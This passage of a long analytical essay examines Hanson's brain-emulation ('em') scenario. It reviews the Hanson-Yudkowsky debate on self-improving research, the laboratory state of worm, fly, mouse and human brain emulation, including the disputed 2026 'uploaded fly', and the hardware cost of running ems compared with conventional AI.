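and e itself rises as K accumulates. Better emulations mean more researchers, who make emulations better still. What happens depends on how quickly e responds to K. If e rises in direct proportion, knowledge grows exponentially. If each advance makes the next one much harder, growth slows down, and if e rises faster than K, growth accelerates without limit until something else stops it. Shulman argued that steady doubling would need a very particular relation between e and K, while a large purchase of hardware could set off an explosion. A project with the first affordable ems might have just such an opportunity, since thousands of human researchers would still have been making progress when it overtook them.

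Hanson replied that Shulman had misunderstood the economics. An em researcher costs its owner whatever the owner could have earned by renting it out, so owning ems gives a firm no special advantage in improving them. Yudkowsky answered that the leading firm gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". This part of the debate is mainly about whether one firm or government could pull ahead of the rest. But the loop could operate across a whole competitive economy, and if it sped up AI research more than other work, it would raise a.

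Hanson uses an example from the history of computing to argue that such loops usually disappoint. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Yet the team did not become dramatically more productive, even at improving tools, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that big advances need thousands of small improvements from a large community as well as a few key ideas.

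Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's tools only slightly improved people's ability to make better tools, whereas a mind that improves minds would greatly increase the ability to make further improvements. He compares the arrival of such minds with the arrival of human brains. An observer who knew only the pace of natural selection would have predicted that brains might speed up design a little, and been wrong by orders of magnitude. The comparison shows that past rates can be a poor guide when a new kind of process takes over the work, but not that em researchers would be such a process. Yudkowsky himself described Hanson's ems as people running on different hardware, living through more of the same history at higher speed.

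### What working ems would reveal about brains

A working emulation would give researchers access to every signal in a human brain. They could stop the emulation, change one part, restart it and compare the results. They might then copy the brain's methods into conventional AI. Sandberg considers this a likely effect of emulation, especially if a lack of new insights is holding back AI progress.

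Hanson compares inspecting ems to learn how to build AI to learning to program by reading the compiled machine code of someone else's tangled program. A reader could see everything the program does and still not learn how to write another. He doubts that inspecting ems would even double the relative speed of AI research. If it did, an em era that would otherwise last ten doublings would still last five.

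The comparison is reasonable if researchers can only observe, but ems would also allow experiments that are impossible on living people. Alexander points out that an em world could remove practical and ethical limits on today's brain research. Researchers could give a thousand identical copies different treatments and restore any that went wrong from a saved version. Similarly, a programmer can learn a good deal about how a tangled program works by experimenting on a thousand copies that they are free to break.

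Two of Hanson's assumptions are in some tension. The first is that brains are hard to understand, since otherwise researchers would use that understanding to build AGI before ems. The second is that brains stay hard to understand through many doublings of the em economy, when the best scientists have far better tools for studying them. Both could be true, since a brain might be a mass of separate tricks with few general principles to find. But our poor understanding of brains today is much better evidence for the first assumption than for the second.

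### Ems altered until they are something else

An era of human-like minds could also end without conventional AI, if engineers learned to change ems a great deal. In the 2008 scenario, Hanson expected developers to cut the cost of running an em by several orders of magnitude soon after the first one worked. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could make emulation software a thousand times more efficient without driving the ems insane would know enough to upgrade them. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably model the brain in far more detail than necessary, so most of the savings would come from removing the excess. That is a good explanation of the first round of savings, but it gives no reason to think that deeper changes would remain out of reach for long.

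Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, considers this one of the most uncertain parts of the book. In *Book review* (2016), he notes that Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an em's IQ before returns diminish. He finds Hanson's reasons why this would barely change the analysis somewhat plausible, but thinks few sceptics would be convinced. McCluskey also describes a case in which engineers emulate a bonobo and then modify it until it is more capable than any human. This would require brains to be only a little easier to improve than Hanson assumes. The most capable workers would then descend from an animal with non-human motives, and economists would find them harder to analyse than ems. McCluskey puts the probability of Hanson's scenario well under 50% but still thinks it worth studying.

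Alexander worries more about changes to motivation than to intelligence. Some drugs already reduce sexual desire, and others help people concentrate. Engineers could produce such effects in one part of an em's brain, without side effects on a body, and reload the em if anything went wrong. An employer could keep its workers permanently focused, or control the parts of their minds that register reward. Alexander expects competition to favor such changes until working ems have little humanity left. Hanson pictures ems who fall in love and take holidays, which seems to Alexander like science fiction that keeps its characters relatable.

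Hanson expects ems to change slowly. Most modifications would be small, and em firms would look for ones that made ems more productive in existing jobs and social arrangements, so minds and institutions would change together. He also expects that as engineers learned to separate useful parts of em brains, developers of conventional AI would build similar parts into their own systems. Ems and conventional AI might then become hard to tell apart before either displaced the other.

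The formula cannot resolve this disagreement because it measures only the time until conventional AI catches up. Even if conventional AI progressed slowly, ems could still become less human-like.

### Where the disagreement lies

The innovation share, *s*, matters least. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 doubles the length of the era, and no plausible value makes a long era short. Reducing Hanson's ten doublings to one requires *a* to be at least 10, and he allows only values below 2.

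In 2008 this was the main point in dispute. Yudkowsky argued that AI would at some point improve locally and very fast, on "a timescale of weeks or hours", a phrase *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the debate. On that view, AI progress would stop depending on the rest of the economy, and economic doublings would be the wrong unit for measuring the remaining progress. Neither side had much direct evidence. The square-root calculation suggests that Hanson's ceiling of 2 is too low if large numbers of ems can work on AI and research drives progress, but it doesn't support a hundredfold speed-up.

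R matters more than a, because a can only shorten an era that R has made possible. The estimates of R above range from 18 doublings to below zero, depending on which researchers one asks and when. Since the poll, conventional AI has also advanced far faster than 5 to 10% in twenty years, most obviously in language. Hanson has become less definite about which kind of mind will come next. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he says the next great speed-up in growth will most likely come from AI, perhaps as brain emulations or in "more alien forms".

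R also depends on when ems arrive, and Hanson offers less evidence on this than on AI. Alexander complains that Hanson sets aside large surveys of AI researchers in favour of his own conversations, yet seems not to have asked a single neuroscientist when emulation might be possible. Hanson relies on a few hopeful articles by futurists. Alexander adds that engineers have rarely succeeded by copying biology in detail. They built cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. In 2016 emulation researchers were still struggling to reproduce the behaviour of a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons. If human emulation is more than a century away, R shrinks by one doubling for every fifteen years of delay.

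## How close laboratories are to emulating a brain

Laboratories now have complete wiring maps of a worm and a fruit fly, and computer models that reproduce a few of each animal's behaviours. No model yet behaves like the whole animal, and work on mammals covers only small pieces of brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the number of people working directly on brain emulation worldwide at fewer than 500.

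### The three tasks

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record the activity of its neurons, map how the neurons connect, and build a computer model that behaves as the brain does.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. For large numbers of neurons, they mostly use calcium imaging, which involves genetically altering neurons so that active ones glow, then filming them through a microscope. This can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, but at only two frames per second. A neuron's electrical pulse, or spike, lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the film can't separate spikes that occur close together. Electrodes can detect individual spikes, but they record from a few thousand neurons at most. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

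Technicians map a brain after death. They preserve it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice through an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish.

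A laboratory with enough microscopes could in principle map a brain of any size, because dead tissue keeps still. Recording activity in a living brain is harder to scale up, because light travels only a short distance through living tissue and electrodes damage whatever they pass through. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore proposes an indirect route for mammals. Researchers would learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then use those rules to predict how the neurons in a mapped mouse or human brain would behave.

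In the running model, each neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing and how strongly each synapse (a junction between two neurons) affects it. Nobody has a good model of the worm because researchers lack the measurements they need to set these numbers. Computing power can't be the reason, since a worm has only about 300 neurons and a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

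### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them, but not how strongly a signal at one synapse pushes the next neuron towards firing, or how many such signals that neuron needs. Electron microscope images show shapes very well but molecules hardly at all, so they contain little information about the receptors at each synapse. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells the neurons do not touch.

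Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters in 2023. They switched on single neurons in a worm's head with light, filmed how the others responded, and measured the effect for 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted, because some passed outside the synapses.

Hanson's comparison of brain emulation to a software emulator is limited, because someone who writes an emulator must know exactly what every instruction of the old computer does, and nobody has an equally accurate account of most types of brain cell.

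### Worms and fish

The table shows how much of each brain researchers have mapped and recorded. The figures come from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses | Recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | all | about 50% |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | all | most of the brain, but without separating every neuron |
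| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | about 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | tiny samples in hospital patients |

John White and colleagues published the first worm connectome, pieced together from several animals, in 1986 after about fifteen years of work. Later maps of individual worms showed that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so even in this very uniform species a standard map does not describe any particular animal.

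A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been building a simulated worm since 2011. Its worm can crawl, but signals run only from the neurons to the body, so it cannot react to what it touches. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues built a model called BAAIWorm, in which signals also run back to the neurons. It senses a simulated environment and moves towards an attractive chemical in realistic zigzags, but this is the only behaviour it reproduces, and it cannot learn. Zhao's team checked five representative neurons of the model's 136 against electrical measurements, and modelled the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled recordings from real worms.

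Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on brain recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring between neurons. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with more data at the same rate.

Critics of brain emulation often ask why it should work in humans when it has not worked in a worm after almost forty years. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Worm neurons also rely less on spikes than human neurons do, and more on chemicals that travel outside synapses. These are fair reasons not to judge the prospects for larger brains by the worm. But modellers of flies and mice also lack enough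 measurements to set their models' parameters.

Young zebrafish may provide the clearest test of whether structure predicts activity. Their bodies are transparent, and researchers have filmed about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours. They expect to complete a connectome of that fish, which would let them compare its predictions with the recorded activity. In an early attempt to predict the fish's activity from recordings alone, extra training on two other fish did not improve a program's predictions.

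### The fruit fly

The FlyWire Consortium, an international group, published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, after 33 person-years of proofreading. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Shiu's team used earlier predictions of which chemicals each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. They based the strength of each connection on the connectome and fitted only the effect of one synapse, using the same value for the whole brain. They chose that value so that signals from sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

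The team then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, such as predictions of which neurons a taste activates and which ones a fly needs in order to feed, and 91% were correct. This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone determines a good deal of behaviour.

Most of the tests, however, concerned two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. Unlike the neurons in a living fly, the model neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. The model also has no hormones and does not learn. Its roughly 127,400 neurons are enough to pass the 90% threshold for a "whole brain" model, but it is still far from an emulation of the fly's brain.

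### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A company video showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The company claimed to have emulated over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, also co-authored the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

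A technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains what the company built. Its engineers joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of fly vision and an existing simulated body, which work together in a loop:

1. Contact with sugar or virtual dust activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
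4. Controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies move the body, which changes what the fly senses.

The engineers chose the links between neurons and instructions by hand. They describe the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on an online forum, argues that a very short script telling the fly to groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video. The brain model may have contributed to the fly's behaviour, but viewers could not tell from the video.

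Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, demonstrated the problem by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. Her team trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, outside scientists said that a randomly wired brain might do as well, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to check whether its model was better than a random one. Shiu agreed that Eon's model was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

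Andregg has answered that uploading comes in degrees, but some of his advisers were not persuaded. Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

More such videos followed the release of a connectome that covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. People posted virtual flies playing the computer games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one piece of music that it could not play others, and it made little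 use of what it saw.

The argument over Eon's fly is partly about how much detail an emulation needs. One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that individual neurons matter less in larger brains, so crude models of them might be good enough. Artificial neural networks, after all, keep working when engineers delete or round off many of their numbers. Another reader replied that small errors cancel out only if they are independent. A tiny dose of LSD shifts signalling across the brain in the same direction, and the effect on the person is large. If an emulation got one chemical pathway wrong everywhere, its errors would not cancel out either.

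### Mice and people

In 2025, a consortium called MICrONS published the largest detailed map of part of a mouse brain, covering a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The consortium also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living cortex. Projects now under way aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Models of the mouse brain cover single regions, such as a column of visual cortex with about 50,000 neurons.

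The most impressive-sounding human-scale result comes from Fudan University in China, where researchers in 2024 simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which would have taken about ten hours. Nobody has mapped all the connections in a human brain, so the team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single neurons. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation showed that existing computers can run as many simplified neurons as a human brain has neurons. It could not have reproduced the author's memories or skills, because the scan did not contain them.

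### Scanning a human brain

Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that twenty electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,700 times as large, so imaging one at the same rate would take about 270,000 microscope-years.

The main alternative is expansion microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The most advanced version has imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, which is slower than an electron microscope. Faster light microscopes do not yet work at the required resolution. The table compares the methods for a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

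| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, at the rate planned for the mouse | 4.4 | 270,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 1.3 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with light microscopes 56 times faster | 75 | 16,000 |

In the last case, a laboratory with 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost roughly $3 to 4 billion, not including chemicals, buildings and well over a thousand technicians. If the tissue needs several rounds of staining to show different molecules, the laboratory would need proportionally more time or more microscopes.

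The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The best compression so far would reduce that to 16 to 22 million drives.

The 2023 estimate for a mouse connectome was $200 to 300 million for imaging and $7 to 21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks one is possible in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI software that traces neurons far more accurately. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a human brain would still cost about $270 billion, so the price has to fall much further. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades.

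Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers could not rescan it if they later learned that they had needed to record another molecule. They would therefore want to scan and emulate at least one mouse successfully before trying a person.

### The rules of learning

Most of the models above keep their synapses fixed while they run. In a real brain, some synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after use, and others change over minutes or hours as memories form. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. A model with fixed synapses might respond like the original brain for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories.

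Such a model would not count as an em in Hanson's sense, because it could do very little useful work. Employers could not train it for a job, and even a spur that works for an hour must remember at the end what it learned at the start.

Researchers know far less about how the connections between neurons change than about how neurons pass signals from moment to moment. Only methods that destroy the tissue can show individual synapses in full detail across a whole brain, so nobody can image the same brain that way twice. Neurons in a dish are easier to follow, but they may not behave as they do in a living animal. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists no substantial datasets on how connections change in zebrafish, whose brain is one of the best-studied small brains.

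To find the rules, researchers could grow many neurons of each type, stimulate them in different ways and measure how they change. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take. If each cost $50 to $100, a million would cost at most $100 million, but a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the microscopes needed for a scan. Most of this would probably be a one-time expense, since people seem to differ more in their wiring than in the rules that change it.

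Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all act on the molecules involved in learning and can noticeably change a person's mood or memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem like the original person at first, then develop different moods and habits over weeks. This change would be hard to detect by comparison, because the scan kills the original. Researchers could check whether an emulated mouse remembered a maze it had learned before the scan, but not whether it behaved a month later as the original would have.

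### If AGI came first

AGI could speed up much of this work by tracing neurons, writing the simulation software and designing better experiments. But it could not make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue much faster, so emulation would still have to wait for several slow physical steps. The durations below are rough guesses about a process nobody has carried out.

| Step | If it goes well | If it goes slowly |
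|---|---|---|
| Work out the learning rules with cultured neurons, which take one to three months to mature | 3 months | 12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then test it | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

The most optimistic figure is about six months, because some of the steps could overlap. That assumes the first mouse emulation works and someone has already paid for an enormous laboratory. The laboratory would need 64,000 of the faster microscopes, costing $11 to 16 billion, to scan a human brain in three months rather than a year. The work would more plausibly take over a year, because researchers would have to return to the tissue if a mouse test failed, and a careful team would probably emulate a monkey before a person.

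AGI might find a shortcut, such as simulating molecules in enough detail to replace many of the experiments on cultured neurons. Researchers would still want to check the results with at least one round of experiments on real cells. A scanner that worked on living brains would save more time but is much less likely. Imaging synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres throughout the brain. The best microscopes for living tissue resolve about a thousand nanometres and reach only about a millimetre deep, while functional MRI covers the whole brain at around 100,000 nanometres.

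A delay of about a year could be long in economic terms. If AGI had already pushed the economy to double every month, the economy would double more times in that year than in Hanson's entire baseline em era. If growth instead took several years to speed up, as Hanson expects, the first ems would arrive in an economy much like today's. In both cases, they would be looking for work that AGI could already do.

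## What an emulation would cost to run beside conventional AI

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and that competition pushes their wages down close to the cost of their hardware. The hardware cost therefore determines which competitors an em can undercut. On today's chips, one em would cost about $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed, while Hanson expects 1,000 times.

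### How many chips one em would need

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes two reference models of a human brain. The simpler treats each neuron as a single point. The more detailed divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the electrical channels in each, and simulates how synapses weaken and recover over a few seconds. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the detailed model needs about 1.4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations a second to run at human speed. Synapses account for 98% of this, because a basic simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second.

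People usually measure AI hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips released in 2022. An H100 can perform about 6.7 × 10^13 of the relevant operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 chips. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a human-scale model as within reach of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical peak of over 10^20 operations a second. But the chips approach that peak only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, which AI programs do most of the time but brain models hardly ever do.

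Moving the data would be even harder. Each synapse takes up about 16 bytes, and reading all of them 10,000 times a second would take the combined memory bandwidth of nine million H100s.

Almost all of this traffic is unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the updates change nothing of interest. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating in one step how far the synapse has recovered since the last spike. This could cut the arithmetic for synapses about 800-fold. The total would fall at most about 50-fold, because the program must still solve the neurons' own equations at every step, and those make up 2% of the original load. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts a reduction of "several orders of magnitude" even for the detailed model, which is hard to reconcile with that 2%.

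Memory then becomes the main constraint. The chips have to hold the state of every synapse in fast memory, including the idle ones. An em that can form long-term memories needs roughly twice as much storage per synapse, though engineers could offset some of this by storing numbers less precisely. The total is about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, has enough fast memory for one such em.

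| Case | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse kept | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Many of the weakest synapses removed | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most synapses removed, weakest first | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The chip counts are rough, and slightly lower than the memory figures require. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works properly after engineers remove its weakest synapses, so the two cheaper cases rest partly on the hope that it would.

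### Why an em could not run a thousand times faster

Hanson expects an em's cost to stay proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. If signal delays were the only limit, an em could run extremely fast.

On a cluster of 20,000 H100s, other limits apply much sooner. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step and exchange results before they start the next. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to solve their equations. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds for each step. At five times human speed, they have 20, which leaves about 9 for everything else. At ten times human speed, they have 10, which is too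 little time to solve the equations.

Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic but cost more and require more communication. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. At 1,000 times, a step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres.

Better engineering could relax this limit. Signals take several milliseconds to travel between distant parts of a brain, so the chips that simulate those parts could exchange messages only every few dozen steps. Engineers could also simulate neighbouring tissue on neighbouring chips. Hanson may therefore be right about what physics allows, but his speeds are far beyond existing hardware. Even five times human speed is ambitious, since the simplified Fudan simulation ran at only 1/120 of human speed.

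Hanson expects slow ems to be very cheap. Slowing an em down reduces its computing costs but not the cost of storing its mind, so beyond some point slowing it further saves little. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* puts his middle estimate for the slowest ems at one ten-billionth of human speed. On H100s, storage already determines the cost at human speed, so slowing an em down would save almost nothing unless its owner moved it to cheaper storage. Running it at five times human speed would cost about the same as running it at human speed.

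The speed limit would greatly shorten an em era in subjective time. Ten months at five times human speed is about four subjective years, compared with 830 in Hanson's baseline. The economy could still double as many times, but no em would have time for a full career, and em society would have little time to develop its own customs.

The same limit weakens Shulman's argument that fast em researchers would soon finish AI. His example of a century of study in eight hours requires ems to run at about 110,000 times human speed. At five times human speed, that study would take twenty years.

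### Beside a human worker

An em that costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at one to five times human speed does an hour of human-equivalent work for $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour, so the em is 40 to 200 times as expensive. The next table shows how many times the em's cost would have to halve to match that professional, or a worker who costs $25 an hour.

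| Hardware and speed | Cost per person-hour | Halvings to match $200 | Halvings to match $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 an hour, five times human speed | $4,000 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| $40,000 an hour, five times human speed | $8,000 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| $40,000 an hour, human speed | $40,000 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| $80,000 an hour, human speed | $80,000 | 8.6 | 11.6 |

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* compares El Capitan with the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer of 2004. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold between the two and memory 540-fold, so memory doubled roughly every 2.2 years. If the cost of an em halved at that pace, ems in the two middle rows would match the $200 worker on cost in 12 to 17 years. This is a rough guide, because it uses the memory capacity of two machines rather than the price of memory. But a human emulation is probably at least that far away, so today's running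 costs do not rule out an em era.

Hanson's growth rate requires a larger fall in cost. For an economy made up mostly of ems to double every month, an em's hardware must earn back its price in about six weeks, even if owners reinvest everything. An em that works around the clock at five times human speed, for $200 per person-hour, earns about $1 million in that time. A leading supercomputer typically costs about $600 million, so the price would have to halve about nine times. It would have to fall further if competition among ems reduced wages, as Hanson expects.

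Hardware supply would be another constraint. If the world had 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, all of them could run about 2,000 ems, who could do the work of 10,000 people. Replacing a billion workers would take 100,000 times as much hardware.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

Simpler neurons would make ems faster but not much cheaper. A point neuron needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with about 3,450 for the five-compartment model, so an em might reach tens of times human speed before communication became the limit. But even if each synapse stored only an address and a fixed strength, at about six bytes, the model would still need a petabyte of memory, or about 13,000 H100s. It also could not learn a job, because its synapses could not change.

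The estimate could also be too low. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments, and both of its models omit the chemicals that adjust activity across whole brain regions. If the neurons' equations took a hundred times as much arithmetic, one em at human speed would need at least 230,000 H100s. The number of synapses is also uncertain. The figure of 170 trillion works out to about 2,000 per neuron, but Schons's figures imply 3,000 to 6,000, which would require 1.5 to 3 times as much memory.

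Special-purpose chips are the best hope for large savings, and Hanson assumes that em hardware would be specialised. Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to each artificial neuron and do most of their work only when spikes arrive, so they move much less data. The largest system that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* mentions is Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would match the number of neurons in a human brain, but matching the synapses would take about 1,300. Detailed neuron models are also hard to adapt to these chips, because the models' voltages change continuously.

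New hardware would have to use far less energy too. At their rated 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts. Hanson expects ems to run on reversible computers, which would recover most of the energy in each operation and use less energy than a brain at the same speed. Nobody yet makes such computers on close to the necessary scale.

### Compressing an em

Simulating a brain in detail may take much more computing than matching its abilities. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match them, given the right software. One H100 can reach that rate on the dense arithmetic that AI uses, for about $2 an hour. Even an event-driven em needs 300 to 1,000 times as many operations.

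Engineers might close some of that gap by distillation, which means training a small neural network to respond as a larger system does. They would run the detailed em, record how each brain region responded to its inputs, and use the recordings as training data. If they could record only what the em said and did, they would have much less information, and training would take far longer.

A small network could probably learn to predict an em's next few seconds of behaviour. Matching how the em's memories and opinions changed would be much harder, and might require recordings of months or years of its life. At five times human speed and $40,000 an hour, a subjective year would take about ten weeks and cost $70 million. That is affordable next to a scan costing billions, especially if the resulting network were cheap to copy. But the engineers would be running a person for subjective years to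 produce training data, and they still couldn't be sure that the smaller network would develop as the em would.

The compressed mind might not count as an em, because it could match the person's behaviour without working internally as her brain does. The compressed mind could still be a human-like digital mind.

Carlsmith's figure is at least as encouraging for conventional AI as for emulation, because he estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain does, not to reproduce a particular brain. An H100 has about one two-thousandth of a byte of memory for each synapse in a human brain, so an emulation that fitted on one chip would have to discard or summarise nearly all the detail in the scan. AI developers can aim for the same efficiency without scanning a brain.

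### Beside conventional AI

The 20,000 H100s that run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. The difference in cost per task is even larger. At $10 to $30 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), a 2,000-word memo costs 3 to 9 cents. An em who needed three subjective hours to write it would cost $24,000 to $120,000. This comparison is biased towards AI, because the em might write a better memo and many models generate extra tokens while they reason. But even with a hundred times as many tokens, the AI would be thousands of times cheaper.

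These ratios matter only for work that AI can do. If ems arrived while conventional AI was still far from human ability, as Hanson assumes, they would compete with people for the jobs AI couldn't do. Ems would then need to be cheaper than human workers, and they could prosper even if AI did other work for almost nothing.

Once AI can do a job, cheaper hardware alone does not make ems more competitive for it. If the price of chips halves, an em and an AI model both cost half as much to run, so their relative cost stays the same. An em's computing requirements are set by the brain, while AI developers often use cheaper hardware to build larger models, so ems could become cheaper relative to the largest AI systems. But an employer would choose the cheapest AI that could do the job, and the cost of running that AI would fall too.

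Past hardware trends also favour AI. Processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. AI is also limited by memory, but it can make better use of the extra processing power than ems can. One stored copy of an AI model can serve many users at once, whereas each em needs its own memory. Copies of the same em could share the list of which neurons connect, but that list makes up only about a fifth of the data, and the rest changes with each copy's experience.

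Better software might help ems more than conventional AI at first, because it could remove the unnecessary detail that Hanson expects in early emulations. After that, engineers improving an em would have to preserve the person, a constraint they wouldn't face when redesigning an AI.

### Work that needs a particular person

Some employers might still want a copy of a particular person. To justify running the copy, a 2,000-hour year of its work would have to be worth at least $16 million at $8,000 per person-hour, or $80 million at $40,000 per person-hour. A few company founders, star performers and investors might qualify. Since scanning destroys the brain, the first candidates would probably be people who were already dying, and their firms or families might pay to keep them at work.

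Customers who simply want a human, such as patients who prefer a human therapist, could hire a living one for far less. Ems might have an advantage in positions of trust, because they start with human values and a known history. But slight errors in an em's learning rules could alter its moods or judgement, and a person's record in ordinary life is limited evidence of how she would behave as one of a thousand copies. An employer who wanted human oversight of an AI could also put living people in charge, with help from other AI systems.

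## How fast conventional AI has advanced, and how human-like it is

Hanson's baseline assumes that conventional AI will be less than halfway to human level when the first ems start work. A human emulation is probably still decades away, so his assumption implies that AI will stay far from human level for decades.

### The pace since 2023

Most leading AI systems today are large language models. They learn to predict the next word fragment in a vast amount of text, then are trained further for particular kinds of work.

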